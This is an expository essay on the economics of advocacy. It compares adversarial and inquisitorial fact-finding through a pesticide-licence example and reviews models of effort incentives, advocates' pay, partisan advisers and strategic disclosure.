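# The Economics of Advocacy: When Paying Opposing Sides Reveals More Truth

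## Two ways of finding facts

The economics of advocacy studies how a decision maker can get facts from people with a stake in the decision. The usual alternative is to pay someone neutral. A court, for example, can send its own investigator or let the two parties each search and argue for their own side. Courts in England and the United States rely on the parties, even though both have a reason to mislead. In the late 1990s, two papers gave formal reasons why this might work. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) bases its argument on the difficulty of motivating a single searcher. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) focuses on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses when no decisive evidence appears.

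Most of the vocabulary comes from law, but the arrangement is common outside it. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) notes that nobody expects a minister of industry to defend the environment. In most European countries, the spending ministries first argue for larger budgets, and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut them.

### A pesticide licence

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to restrict the licence of a pesticide already on the market, extend it to more crops, or leave it unchanged. The right choice depends on two facts: whether the pesticide seriously harms bees, and whether it would bring a large benefit on crops where farmers cannot yet use it. If there is harm but no such benefit, she should restrict the licence. If there is benefit but no harm, she should extend it. If there is both harm and benefit, they cancel out and she should leave the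 licence unchanged, as she should if there is neither.

She cannot run the field trials herself. She can hire one investigator with no stake in the outcome to look into both harm and benefit. Or she can hire two advocates, one who gains if she restricts the licence and one who gains if she widens it.

The basic structure of this example comes from Dewatripont and Tirole, as restated by Beniers and colleagues. Harm and benefit are independent of each other, and each is present with probability α. Searching for either one takes effort K. A search finds proof with probability q if what it is looking for is present, and finds nothing otherwise. For illustration, suppose α is one half and q is four fifths, so any one search succeeds with probability αq, or 40 percent.

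### Who gathers the evidence

In an adversarial procedure, the opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and the judge decides based on what they present. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge, or an investigator working for the judge, gathers the evidence. "Judge" here means whoever decides based on the evidence, which includes the regulator. She uses an adversarial procedure if she hires the two advocates and an inquisitorial one if she hires the neutral investigator.

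People often associate these words with other features of trials, such as juries and cross-examination. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), the comparative lawyer Damaska separates those features from the question of who collects the evidence. In the Continental style of trial he describes, witnesses belong to the court. A witness first tells the story in his own words, and then the judge, who has already read a file on the case, asks most of the questions. In the Anglo-American style, each party calls its own witnesses, often after hearing their testimony in the lawyer's office, and the other side cross-examines them before a largely passive judge. Damaska thought these differences in how evidence comes out at trial mattered far less than the difference between one-sided and two-sided collection of evidence, which is a good reason to define the procedures by who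 gathers the evidence.

By that definition, real legal systems are mixtures. *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems*, by Cavallini and Cirillo, shows that civil courts in Germany and Italy, the textbook examples of inquisitorial justice, have few inquisitorial features. Only the parties may introduce facts, and with few exceptions the judge cannot call witnesses whom neither side has named. The judge does decide which of the proposed witnesses to hear, and controls the questioning. (Judges in criminal cases have much wider powers.) American judges increasingly manage cases before trial, and 95 to 97 percent of civil cases end without a trial. Comparing German with American courts is therefore at best a rough comparison of inquisitorial and adversarial procedure.

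The definition also applies in other settings. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study how communities on the chat platform Discord handle harassment complaints. Based on interviews with five moderators and seven users, the paper concludes that most of these reporting systems are inquisitorial, because a moderator takes the complaint and leads the search for evidence.

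### Evidence, belief and effort

How far the regulator can use what a biased person tells her depends on whether it is a mere assertion or hard evidence. Anyone can assert without penalty that a pesticide is harmless, whether or not it is, so a conflict of interest makes such assertions much less informative. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that this kind of communication improves as the interests of speaker and listener come closer together, which would be a reason not to hire advocates if they could offer only assertions. The owner of hard evidence can withhold it but cannot forge it, so the regulator can accept an authenticated trial result even from a person she does not trust at all. In Cao and Sun's (2026) *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, for instance, an advocate may reveal or suppress an observation but may not alter or invent one. Most of the models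 that favour advocates assume hard evidence, and Beniers and colleagues also rule out withholding it. Actual field trials don't fully fit this assumption, since whoever runs them chooses the site and the season.

The regulator also has to interpret a search that finds nothing. She can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new information. Of 100 pesticides like hers, 50 harm bees, and a careful search proves it for 40 of those 50. The search finds nothing for the other 60, of which 50 are harmless and 10 are harmful. So when an honest searcher finds nothing, the probability of harm falls from one half to 10 in 60, or one sixth. In symbols, it falls from α to α(1−q)/(1−αq).

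This calculation assumes that the investigator searched, which the regulator usually cannot verify. An investigator who spent a season in the fields and found nothing hands in the same report as one who stayed at home. Economists call this problem moral hazard, where an employer pays for effort that she cannot see and that is a burden to the employee. If nobody searched, an empty report is not evidence, and the probability of harm should stay at one half. *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2026) builds a theory of lobbying on this problem. In its model, the decision maker sees only what the lobbyists choose to show her, and she has to interpret their silence based on how much she expects them to have searched.

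Her expectations therefore have to match their conduct, as they do in an equilibrium, where each person does what is best for himself given what the others do, and everyone's expectations about the others are correct. Suppose the investigator draws a fixed salary and cares only about money and effort. There is no equilibrium in which he searches and the regulator trusts his empty reports, because once she trusts them he can save himself the effort K and still collect his salary. In the only equilibrium, he never searches and she ignores his empty reports. This is too bleak a description of real investigators, who have professional pride and reputations to lose, but it explains why pay matters so much in the models that follow. To get someone who responds only to money to search, the regulator must tie his pay to something she can observe, either the evidence he produces or the decision she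 makes.

### Four standards of comparison

Writers on the subject compare the procedures by at least four standards: how many facts each brings out, how often it leads to the right decision, how much it costs, and whether the parties think it fair. They do not always say which standard they are using.

The first two are easy to run together, and the pesticide shows why they differ. If the regulator gets no information at all, she leaves the licence as it is and is right half the time. Now let someone search carefully for harm and nobody search for benefit. In 40 percent of cases she learns a new and relevant fact. She is still right only half the time. Whatever she has learned about the bees, the benefit remains a coin toss, and the right decision turns on it. The gain comes only when both searches take place:

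| What the two searches find | Probability | Her decision | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of harm and of benefit | 16% | Leave as it is | 100% |
| Proof of harm only | 24% | Restrict | 83% |
| Proof of benefit only | 24% | Widen | 83% |
| Nothing | 36% | Leave as it is | 72% |

Across these cases, she decides correctly 82 percent of the time. The increase from 50 percent depends partly on the example's round numbers, and the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. But the worry about half an investigation applies more generally, because more facts from one side don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

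Facts from both sides can also mislead, even when they are all true. Cao and Sun give an example in which an observation equals 9 one time in five and 4 the rest of the time, so the correct decision is the average, 5. One advocate wants a higher number and shows only nines, while the other wants a lower one and shows only fours. If both fill the same amount of space, a judge who averages what she sees arrives at 6.5. If she instead gives each side the same number of slots, assigns every slot to a particular observation in advance, and leaves it blank when the owner withholds that observation, the first advocate can fill only a fifth of his slots and the second four fifths of his. The record then contains 20 percent nines and 80 percent fours, and its average is 5. The example assumes a judge who makes no allowance for selection; a shrewder one would come closer to 5 even under the first rule.

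Counting how often the decision is right also leaves out how much each kind of mistake matters. Beniers and colleagues distinguish inertia (leaving things alone when a change was right), extremism (making a change when leaving things alone was right) and misguided activism (changing in the wrong direction). When the regulator has proof of harm and none of benefit, there is still a one-in-six chance that the benefit exists and she ought to do nothing. She should still restrict the licence unless a needless restriction is more than five times as bad as a missed one. Damaska makes a similar point about criminal trials, where a procedure that convicts fewer innocent people may still get more cases wrong in total.

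He saw two further obstacles to measuring accuracy. One is that "truth" covers both facts and assessments. When a driver is charged with manslaughter, his speed is a fact, but whether he fell short of the legal standard of care is an assessment, which can be correct or incorrect only within a body of law. The other is that researchers who study real cases have nothing to check the verdict against. If they knew independently what had happened, there would have been little need for the trial. This is why so much of the evidence on accuracy comes from laboratories, where the experimenter writes the facts of the case.

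Cost includes the effort of searching, any pay beyond what that effort requires (economists call the excess a rent), and delay. Reducing one of these can increase another. Beniers and colleagues find that a decision maker whose advocates search one after the other pays smaller rents, but she either waits longer or learns less. Scholars do not agree on which procedure costs less overall. Posner writes in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* that the inquisitorial system looks more efficient at first glance, but he suspects that this is an illusion, created partly by the greater public visibility of adversarial trials. Demougin and Deffains present a model in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* in which the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost. They still allow that the inquisitorial procedure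 may be better, because it gives the state control of all spending on investigation, whereas the parties' wealth limits that spending under the adversarial procedure.

A separate literature on fairness starts from the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who argued in 1978 that inquisitorial procedure suits disputes about truth and adversarial procedure suits disputes about justice. Parties who control the evidence can tell their own story and are more likely to accept the result as fair, although the evidence may be slanted. Sevier (2020), in *A \[Relational\] Theory of Procedure*, tested whether the public agrees. He had 198 Americans read about a woman suing a drug company over an antibiotic. Half read that the parties called and questioned the witnesses, and half that the judge did. On seven-point scales, the inquisitorial version scored higher for getting at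 the truth (5.13 against 4.62) and the adversarial version higher for justice (5.08 against 3.67). Participants were rating written descriptions, so the scores don't show which procedure finds more truth. The results may not hold outside America either. Sevier cites earlier work in which Dutch participants thought the inquisitorial procedure fairer.

Thibaut and Walker would have sent purely scientific disputes to an inquisitorial body, because they thought everybody gains from the right answer to a scientific question. That reasoning is hard to apply to the pesticide, because whether it kills bees is a scientific question, yet the manufacturer does not gain from the right answer if it is yes. Thibaut and Walker recognised such mixed disputes but thought them rare. They proposed to settle the facts first by one procedure and then divide the gains and losses by another. The American government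 came close to trying something similar in the 1970s, when the Ford administration took up the idea of a "science court" for technical questions in public policy. At a hearing in 1976, critics doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the politics, and some feared that cross-examination would hinder fact-finding. The planned test case never took place.

### The question

One procedure is unlikely to come out ahead on all four standards, and the models disagree even on accuracy alone. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against an ideal investigator's neutrality and find that neither regime dominates. Shin finds the adversarial procedure strictly superior, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. The useful question is under which conditions two biased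 searchers reveal more than one unbiased searcher does.

In the pesticide example, the regulator is right 82 percent of the time if one neutral investigator carries out both searches carefully and reports everything, and she is right just as often if two opposing advocates do the same. Any advantage in accuracy must therefore come from how hard people search when she cannot see them, what they do with the evidence they find, or how she interprets what they report.

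## Why one investigator will not search equally for both sides

Dewatripont and Tirole base their case for advocates on the effort people put into searching for evidence. They argue that when a decision maker can reward people only according to her final decision, getting one person to search for both sides is expensive and sometimes impossible. Two people with opposite stakes will do the same work for pay that only covers the cost of their effort.

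Economists had already studied what interested parties choose to disclose, but *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* points out that most of that work took the evidence as given. Here someone has to find the evidence first. Tirole (1993) set out an early version of the argument in *The Internal Organization of Government*, drawing on the two economists' joint work. He asked why governments give each ministry a cause that conflicts with some other ministry's, instead of acting as one coherent body.

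### Findings that cancel

The pesticide example has two causes, restricting the licence and widening it. As before, searching for evidence on either one takes effort worth K and has a 40 percent chance of success, here called x. The regulator changes the licence only if she has proof for one cause and none for the other. Nobody can forge a finding or, for now, hide one. The people she hires care only about money and effort, do not mind risk, and never have to pay her.

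She sees whatever evidence they bring, but their pay cannot depend on it. She can only offer a decision-based reward, which depends on what she decides. This is because anyone can check afterwards whether she restricted the licence, but it is much harder to describe in a contract every kind of evidence that would deserve a bonus. Tirole's examples are a lawyer whose fee depends on winning and on the damages, and a minister who keeps his post if his ministry does well, whatever the quality of his arguments. He admits that he is overstating the point, since people close to a decision remember who made a good case, and that helps a career.

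Suppose she hires one neutral investigator, whose pay depends only on what happens to the licence. The licence stays as it is if he finds proof of both harm and benefit, if he searches for both and finds nothing, or if he doesn't search at all. He therefore earns the same for finding proof on both sides as for doing no work.

The regulator cannot fix this by paying the investigator when the licence stays unchanged. It stays unchanged 52 percent of the time if he carries out both searches and always if he carries out neither, so such a bonus would pay him most for doing nothing. She therefore has to pay him for a change in either direction.

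### The price of two searches

Let w be his reward if the licence changes. With one search, the chance of a change is x, or 40 percent. With two, the licence changes only if exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2x(1−x), or 48 percent. The second search takes as much effort as the first but raises his chance of receiving w by only eight percentage points.

The investigator will do both searches rather than one only if 2x(1−x)w − 2K is at least xw − K, which means the reward w must be at least K/[x(1−2x)]. If K is 1 and x is 0.4, the reward has to be 12.5. He collects it 48 percent of the time, so his expected pay is 6 for work that costs him 2. The other 4 is rent, which in general equals 2Kx/(1−2x). Offering more for one direction than for the other does not make him cheaper to employ, because it makes him more reluctant to look for evidence that points the other way.

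Two advocates are simpler to pay. The advocate for restriction gets a reward only if the regulator restricts the licence, which requires that his search succeed and his opponent's fail. The chance of that is x(1−x), or 24 percent, if he searches, and zero if he does not. His reward must therefore be K/[x(1−x)], or about 4.17, which is the formula Tirole also gives. His expected pay is then exactly 1, the cost of his effort, and the same is true for his opponent. The regulator gets both searches for 2 instead of 6. An advocate who suspects that his opponent is idle has more reason to search, because his own chance of winning rises to 40 percent.

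The gap depends heavily on how likely a search is to succeed. With K equal to 1:

| Chance that one search succeeds | Chance of a change after both searches | Investigator's reward for a change | His expected pay | Expected pay of two advocates together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 12.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 20% | 32% | 8.3 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 30% | 42% | 8.3 | 3.50 | 2 |
| 40% | 48% | 12.5 | 6 | 2 |
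| 45% | 49.5% | 22.2 | 11 | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | No sum is enough | – | 2 |
| 60% | 48% | No sum is enough | – | 2 |

Once x reaches one half, the second search adds nothing to the investigator's chance of a reward, and beyond that it reduces it. At 60 percent, an investigator already looking for harm would lower his chance of earning the bonus from 60 to 48 percent by also looking for benefit, so no bonus, however large, will persuade him to do both. At the top of the table, where x is low, this is hardly a problem, since one neutral investigator costs only an eighth more than two advocates. The argument for advocates is therefore strongest where a competent search usually finds something on either side, as in many policy disputes, and weaker in cases such as the search for a rare side effect.

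The rent, unlike the impossibility, depends on the investigator's pay never falling below zero. If he could put down a deposit of 4 before starting, the regulator could keep it, and her net cost would return to 2. But no deposit helps once x reaches one half. The rent is a cost to the regulator's budget but not to society, because it only moves money from her to him.

### Stopping after the first success

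The figure of 6 applies when the investigator commits to both searches before seeing either result. Most investigations go one step at a time, which makes the regulator's position worse.

Suppose the investigator looks for harm first and finds proof. His reward is now certain. Looking for benefit would take more effort and could only lose him the reward, so he stops, however large the reward and however small x is. Changing the payments does not solve this. He would continue after finding harm only if an unchanged licence paid him more than a restricted one, and after failing to find harm only if a widened licence paid him more than an unchanged one. But those rewards would make him an advocate for widening, and he would never look for harm at all. When the searches happen in sequence and pay depends only on the final decision, no set of payments will make one person search fully for both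 sides.

A single investigator costs the regulator little but searches unevenly. A reward of 2.5 for any change to the licence makes him look for harm and, if he finds none, for benefit. His expected pay is 1.6, which just covers his effort. But in 40 percent of cases he finds proof of harm and stops without looking for benefit, so her decision is no better than a coin toss. Overall she is right 66 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent when both searches always take place. The order of the searches also matters, because if he starts with harm, she restricts the licence in 40 percent of cases and widens it in 24 percent, although the two causes are equally strong.

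Tirole mentions that letting the investigator discard one of two conflicting findings would restore his motivation to search, but the regulator would then never learn of the conflict.

### Paying for the evidence itself

This problem arises only if pay cannot depend on the evidence found. Suppose the regulator can promise K/x, or 2.5, for each finding. Each search then has an expected reward of exactly 1, whatever the other search produces, and two conflicting findings earn 5 instead of nothing. One neutral investigator will do both searches for an expected reward of 2. Tirole likewise says that with such rewards it makes no difference whether she employs one agent or two.

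The premise is weak in the pesticide case. A regulator can specify beforehand how many hives to monitor, for how long, and what loss of bees counts as harm, then pay for a trial that meets those terms. Such a contract is possible to write, though paying for results that meet a threshold creates its own temptations. Writing one is much harder for a lawsuit over what two business partners promised each other, where nobody knows at the outset whether the decisive evidence will be a letter, an invoice or a former secretary's testimony. Professional reputation is an intermediate case, because an investigator whose next job depends on being known as thorough already has a weak evidence-based reward, whatever his contract covers. The model of Dewatripont and Tirole applies best where evidence is varied and unpredictable and few outsiders can judge the quality of the search.

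Even when pay can depend on evidence, there may be a reason to prefer people who take sides. Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, allows contracts that depend on both the information provided and the decision, and finds that partisan agents still cost less than impartial ones, especially when they advocate for opposing causes. Kim's partisans differ from the advocates discussed so far, who wanted one result only because of their contracts.

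The pesticide example suggests why real partisans cost the regulator less than hired advocates. For a beekeeper who hates the product, proof of harm always moves the decision one step his way, from widened to unchanged if the other side has proved benefit, and from unchanged to restricted if it has not. If each step is worth 2.5 to him, he will search without pay. If each step is worth 1, the regulator need add only 1.5 per finding. Forcing a draw is worth as much to him as turning a draw into a win, so his finding keeps its full value to him even when the other side has one too. The hired advocate, paid 4.17 for a win and nothing otherwise, gained nothing by forcing a draw. The regulator saves money only if each side has a partisan who cares enough, and farmers who might one day want the product on other crops may care less than beekeepers do.

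### Evidence that arrives over time

A hired advocate's indifference to a draw does no harm if both advocates search at the same time and report together. Beniers and colleagues analyze the case where the advocates can search in two rounds and see each other's results in between.

After a first season without proof, the probability of harm falls to one sixth. A second season therefore has only a 13 percent chance of finding proof, but takes the same effort. Suppose one advocate proves harm in the first season and the other finds nothing. The other can no longer win, because the best he can achieve is an unchanged licence. If he is paid only for winning, he stops searching, and the regulator again gets half an investigation, even with two advocates.

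To keep an advocate searching, the regulator has to pay for a draw. The payment when the licence is unchanged is K divided by the 13 percent chance, or 7.5. A win must pay twice that, or 15, because otherwise an advocate who sees that neither side has found anything will stop searching and collect the payment for a draw. Each advocate now expects to receive 7.5 for effort that costs him 1.6 on average, leaving a rent of 5.9. This removes the advocates' great advantage in the simple model, which was that they earned no rent. These numbers are high because the first season is so thorough that a second is barely worth having, but some rent remains whenever the regulator wants both sides to keep looking.

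Of the 5.9, about 3.9 comes from rewarding a result that an advocate can sometimes get by doing nothing, and the remaining 2 comes from the worsening odds. Pay high enough to make a second season worthwhile despite its poor odds is too generous to someone who succeeds in the first. Beniers and colleagues note that this would be true even if evidence could be paid for directly.

Writing a new contract after the first season is a flawed remedy because it gives both advocates a reason to delay searching. The new terms would be based on the assumption that each advocate had already searched once and found nothing, so one who had secretly not searched would have much better odds of success than the terms reflected. The person hiring them could avoid this by bringing in a third person for the second season, but she would risk losing whatever the original advocate had learned about the subject.

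A neater solution is to make the advocates take turns. One searches for harm in the first season, and the other searches for benefit in the second. The second advocate gets 2.5 for an unchanged licence if the first has found proof of harm, or 2.5 for a widened licence if not. Either way he earns the money only by finding proof of benefit, so his decision-based reward works exactly like an evidence-based one. The first advocate still gets 4.17 for a restricted licence. Neither earns a rent, and the total is back to 2.

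But each cause now gets only one season of searching. Giving each cause two seasons takes four seasons in total, and the rent per advocate then falls only from 5.9 to 2. How much delay that saving justifies depends on what the pesticide does in the meantime.

Sometimes the reason to take turns is simply to save the cost of a second search. Beniers and colleagues point to a model by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner of a firm inclined to expand its existing production. The sales department, which wants a new product, has to make its case first. The production department needs to look for a reply only if the sales department finds some evidence, so the firm often pays for just one search.

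Taking turns also weakens the argument for employing two people. If the regulator can make pay depend on what came to light in the first season, she can do the same with a single neutral investigator. She announces a provisional decision after the search for harm and pays him 2.5 if that decision is to restrict the product. After the search for benefit, she pays him another 2.5 if the final decision is one step more favourable to the product than the provisional one. He keeps the first payment even if his second finding cancels the first in her decision. The total is again 2, with no rent. Beniers and colleagues do not discuss this arrangement, but it follows from their assumptions. It also narrows the claim for advocacy. The neutral investigator fails because all his pay depends on one final decision, and a procedure with an honest interim ruling on each issue would remove much of his reluctance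 to investigate the second.

### Searching without pay

People also investigate because they think others are wrong. Che and Kartik (2008) model this without payments in *Opinions as Incentives*. A decision maker and her adviser both want the decision to match the facts as closely as possible, but they start with different beliefs about those facts. The adviser chooses how much effort to put into searching, and more effort makes him more likely to find hard but imperfect evidence. He can withhold the evidence but cannot alter it.

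Disagreeing with a regulator can motivate an adviser to look for evidence. Suppose the right decision is a number, which the regulator guesses is 0 and the adviser guesses is 1. Each assigns the truth a variance of 1 around their own guess. The evidence has an error with the same variance, so each would move halfway from their guess towards whatever it indicated. The loss from a mistaken decision is the square of its distance from the truth. An adviser who shared the regulator's guess would expect the evidence to reduce that loss from 1 to 0.5. The adviser who disagrees expects a loss of 2 if the regulator decides without the evidence and 0.75 if she sees it first. If he would report whatever he found, evidence is therefore worth 1.25 to him, compared with 0.5 to the like-minded adviser.

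The difference comes from his confidence that the evidence will prove him right, which Che and Kartik call the persuasion motive. They find another motive in how the regulator treats silence. She knows he may be withholding evidence against his opinion, so when he reports nothing, she moves her decision away from that opinion. He can avoid this by finding evidence that supports him.

An adviser who disagrees with the regulator withholds some evidence, and the resulting loss grows with the disagreement. Che and Kartik show that she should still choose an adviser who disagrees with her at least a little, though not necessarily the most extreme partisan available. When the disagreement is small, the loss from withheld evidence is negligible compared with the gain in effort.

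In Che and Kartik's model, wanting a different result from the regulator motivates an adviser to search much less than holding a different opinion does. An adviser who wants a higher number but shares the regulator's beliefs does not expect the evidence to raise her estimate on average. He therefore has no persuasion motive, and Che and Kartik find no clear benefit in hiring him for his preference alone. A hired advocate has a reason to search even without that expectation, because his pay jumps when the decision crosses a threshold. Preference does help when it points the same way as opinion. An adviser who wants a restriction and is sure that the evidence will justify one works hardest, while one who wants a restriction but doubts that the facts support it has less reason to look.

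Both motives disappear if the regulator lets the adviser make the decision, because he then has nobody to persuade and nobody who will hold his silence against him. An investigator with the power to decide may therefore search less than one who has to convince somebody else. In *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016) reach the related result that a decision maker who does her own research may make less precise decisions than if she had relied on a biased expert, even one no better at research than her.

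These results support using people who disagree with the judge. They give less support for setting two such people against each other, because the models of Che and Kartik and of Argenziano and colleagues have only one adviser. They also don't show what that adviser will investigate when there are several things to find out. Benkert, Matysková and Starkov (2024) study a researcher who must divide a fixed budget of tests among several unknown attributes, much as the investigator must divide his time between harm and benefit. How she divides it depends on how far she and the decision maker disagree, and if she expects the decision maker to overreact to new information, she chooses to learn nothing.

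That result appears to conflict with *Motivating Agents to Acquire Information* (2017), in which a decision maker's overreaction motivates advisers to gather information. Two advisers care about the decision and their findings become public, but the decision maker cannot be sure how accurate the findings are and cannot pay the advisers. She does best by making her decision exceedingly sensitive to their combined findings. Both results can hold because the settings differ. In the 2017 model, the decision maker uses her strong response to exploit the advisers' wish for influence, whereas the researcher in the other model stays ignorant because she dislikes what the decision maker would do with the results. A regulator who hoped to motivate people by promising to act boldly on their findings would need to know whether they wanted influence or would avoid searching because they disliked how she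 would respond.

### The judge's own incentives

The argument so far assumes that the regulator always makes the best decision the evidence allows, which Tirole calls a strong assumption. Dewatripont and Tirole claim that advocacy has a second benefit when the assumption fails. Iossa and Palumbo (2002), in *Decision Rules and Information Provision*, summarise this benefit as a check on abusive decisions in either direction.

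The pay scheme for the pesticide shows how this could work. Suppose there is proof of harm and none of benefit, but the regulator is friendly with the manufacturer and widens the licence. The neutral investigator has no reason to complain, since he gets his 12.5 for a change in either direction, but the advocate for restriction does, because he has lost 4.17 that he had earned. If there were proof only of benefit and she restricted the licence, his opponent would protest instead. This protection fails if she widens the licence with no evidence at all. The advocate for restriction then loses nothing, because he would not have been paid for an unchanged licence either, so the objection has to come from someone with a real stake, such as the beekeeper.

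Iossa and Palumbo examine this kind of monitoring in more detail. In their model, only one of two parties is in the right, the decision maker may gain privately from deciding wrongly, and the losing party can appeal at a cost. The evidence comes either from the parties or from an investigator on a fixed wage. In the main version, the investigator searches properly and reports truthfully, so the problem on which Dewatripont and Tirole build their case does not arise. Without appeals, he is the better source of evidence. If each search succeeds 40 percent of the time, his two searches leave the decision maker without hard evidence in 36 percent of cases. One search by each party leaves her without it in 60 percent, because a party who finds evidence against himself keeps quiet.

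The possibility of appeal can favor having the parties, rather than an investigator, supply the evidence. A party who knows that his opponent hides damaging evidence has more reason to think more evidence exists, so he is more willing to challenge a bad decision, and a corrupt decision maker is more likely to get caught. Iossa and Palumbo conclude that the parties should supply the evidence when the decision maker has wide discretion, and that an investigator is better when rules leave the decision maker little room for abuse. Their article *Information Provision and Monitoring of the Decision-Maker* likewise finds that appeals work better, and decision makers behave less opportunistically, when the parties supply the evidence.

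They see the same pattern in antitrust law. American law leaves much to the courts and gives the companies involved great control over the facts, while in Europe the Commission does most of the investigating under more detailed rules. They draw a similar contrast between common-law and civil-law courts, but that comparison is weaker because civil courts in Germany and Italy also depend on the parties for their facts.

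A judge who does the investigating herself faces these difficulties together. In a criminal case she has to look for evidence of guilt, look for evidence of innocence, and reach a verdict. Nakao and Tsumagari (2012), in *The Inquisitor Judge's Trilemma*, show that there may be no incentive that improves her work on one of these tasks without damaging her work on another. The available incentives may be so limited that none induces her to investigate hard.

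Nakao and Tsumagari also compare the judge's desire to avoid a wrong verdict with the parties' desire to win. If the desire to win is stronger, the adversarial procedure is better at collecting costly evidence. But that advantage may disappear if the same desire leads the parties to obscure the evidence instead of revealing it.

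## What a judge can infer when an advocate stays silent

Suppose the pesticide's manufacturer has already finished a field trial on bees. He can show the regulator the result or withhold it, but he cannot alter it. (Advocates who can distort what they report are a separate problem.) What she learns depends on how she interprets his silence.

To simplify the arithmetic, we can ignore the benefit on other crops and label each possible trial result with the belief it justifies, so that anyone who sees a result of 0.3 should think there is a 30 percent chance that the pesticide is safe for bees. All results from 0 to 1 are equally likely, so the regulator starts with a belief of one half. The safer she thinks the pesticide is, the more fields she opens to it, and the manufacturer's profit rises in proportion to her belief.

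### Unravelling

If the regulator knows that the manufacturer has a result, he cannot keep it from her. Suppose she expected him to stay silent whatever he had found. Silence would leave her belief at 0.5, so he would do better to show any result above 0.5. Knowing this, she would conclude from silence that the result was below 0.5, and her belief would drop to the average of those results, 0.25. He would then want to show any result between 0.25 and 0.5 as well, and her belief after silence would drop to 0.125. Her belief keeps falling in this way until he would gain by showing any result above 0.

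Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart described it in 1980, and Milgrom (1981) described it in *Good News and Bad News*. In any group of silent manufacturers, the regulator assumes that each one has the group's average result. The manufacturer with the best result is above that average, so he gains by speaking up. She can therefore treat silence as the worst possible news from the start, instead of going through the rounds one by one. One biased party then reveals everything, without an opponent or an investigator.

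This is why Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between parties may be unnecessary. But their result holds only if the decision maker thinks strategically, knows what the party wants, and knows enough about the subject to notice what is missing. A regulator who knows that a trial counted dead adult bees, but doesn't know that it also counted larvae, will not become suspicious when the manufacturer says nothing about larvae.

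### When the judge is naive

Milgrom and Roberts contrast this sophisticated decision maker with an unsophisticated, or naive, one. A naive regulator learns only from what people show her. If the manufacturer says nothing, her belief stays at 0.5, so he hides every result below 0.5 and shows the rest. Her belief is then 0.5 half the time and averages 0.75 the other half, so it averages 0.625 overall for a pesticide whose true average is 0.5.

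Suppose the beekeepers also have the result. They want the judge to believe it is low, so they publish it if it is below 0.5, and the manufacturer publishes it if it is above 0.5. The judge then learns every result, even though she still infers nothing from silence. The same thing happens when the evidence comes in pieces. If the manufacturer publishes only the test sites where the bees did well, the beekeepers add the sites where bees died. If the beekeepers leave out some of the good sites, the manufacturer adds them. As long as the judge's decision is wrong, one side has both a reason to correct it and the evidence to do so.

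The argument works only if every wrong decision harms someone who can disprove it. If the beekeepers have no copy of the trial, the manufacturer can hide a bad result from the naive regulator. If the pesticide also poisons a river, but this harms neither the manufacturer nor the beekeepers, neither will bring it up. Milgrom and Roberts therefore find that competition is not in general enough for a naive or poorly informed decision maker. It can make up for her lack of knowledge and scepticism when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or when she aims to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings she needs both competition and scepticism.

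Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, study a decision maker who is neither naive nor fully sophisticated. She knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies, and the speakers can prove only some of their claims. Lipman and Seppi find that she needs surprisingly little proof to reach the right conclusion if she knows that the speakers' preferences conflict. She would need to know much more to interpret one party's silence correctly.

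### A party who may know nothing

Unravelling also fails when the regulator cannot be sure that the manufacturer has a result, since the trial may never have taken place or bad weather may have ruined it. The manufacturer can prove that he has a result by showing it, but he cannot prove that he has none. His silence may therefore be innocent, so a manufacturer who hides a bad result can be mistaken for one who has none. Ronald Dye analyzed this case in 1985.

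Let p be the chance that he has a result, and suppose he hides every result below some threshold t. When he is silent, either he knows nothing, in which case her belief should be ½, or he is hiding something, in which case it should be t/2, the average of the hidden results. Weighting these by how often each occurs gives her belief after silence:

[(1−p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] / (1 − p + pt)

A manufacturer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between showing it and keeping quiet, so this expression has to equal t. The solution is t = √(1−p) / (1 + √(1−p)). He hides everything below about 0.41 if he has a result half the time, and everything below about 0.24 if he has one 90 percent of the time.

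| Chance that he has a result | Results he hides | Share of silences that are suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | Below 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 90% |
| 100% | None | – |

A manufacturer can hide less when the judge expects him to be better informed. This hurts a manufacturer who has no result. If the judge thinks he is 90 percent likely to have one, his honest silence lowers her belief from 0.5 to 0.24, and he can do nothing about it. A rule that made every trial public when it started would help both of them, because she would then know whose silence to distrust.

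### Why an opponent's evidence may change nothing

Suppose the beekeepers may have run a trial of their own. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that if disclosing and hiding evidence are both free, the manufacturer hides exactly the results he would have hidden if he were the only party. He doesn't disclose more to counter the beekeepers' evidence, or less because his own evidence now matters less to the outcome.

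In their model, as in Dye's, each party has evidence with some probability, and the parties' evidence is independent given the truth. Two trials run by different teams in different places would roughly fit this assumption. Each party's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the regulator's belief. Because the trials are independent, she can update on the manufacturer's message first and then on the beekeepers'. A higher belief after his message means a higher belief at the end, whatever the beekeepers show. So he tries to get the most favorable belief he can from his own message, as he would if he were alone. The regulator gains from the second party because she hears two messages, each as informative as it would be alone.

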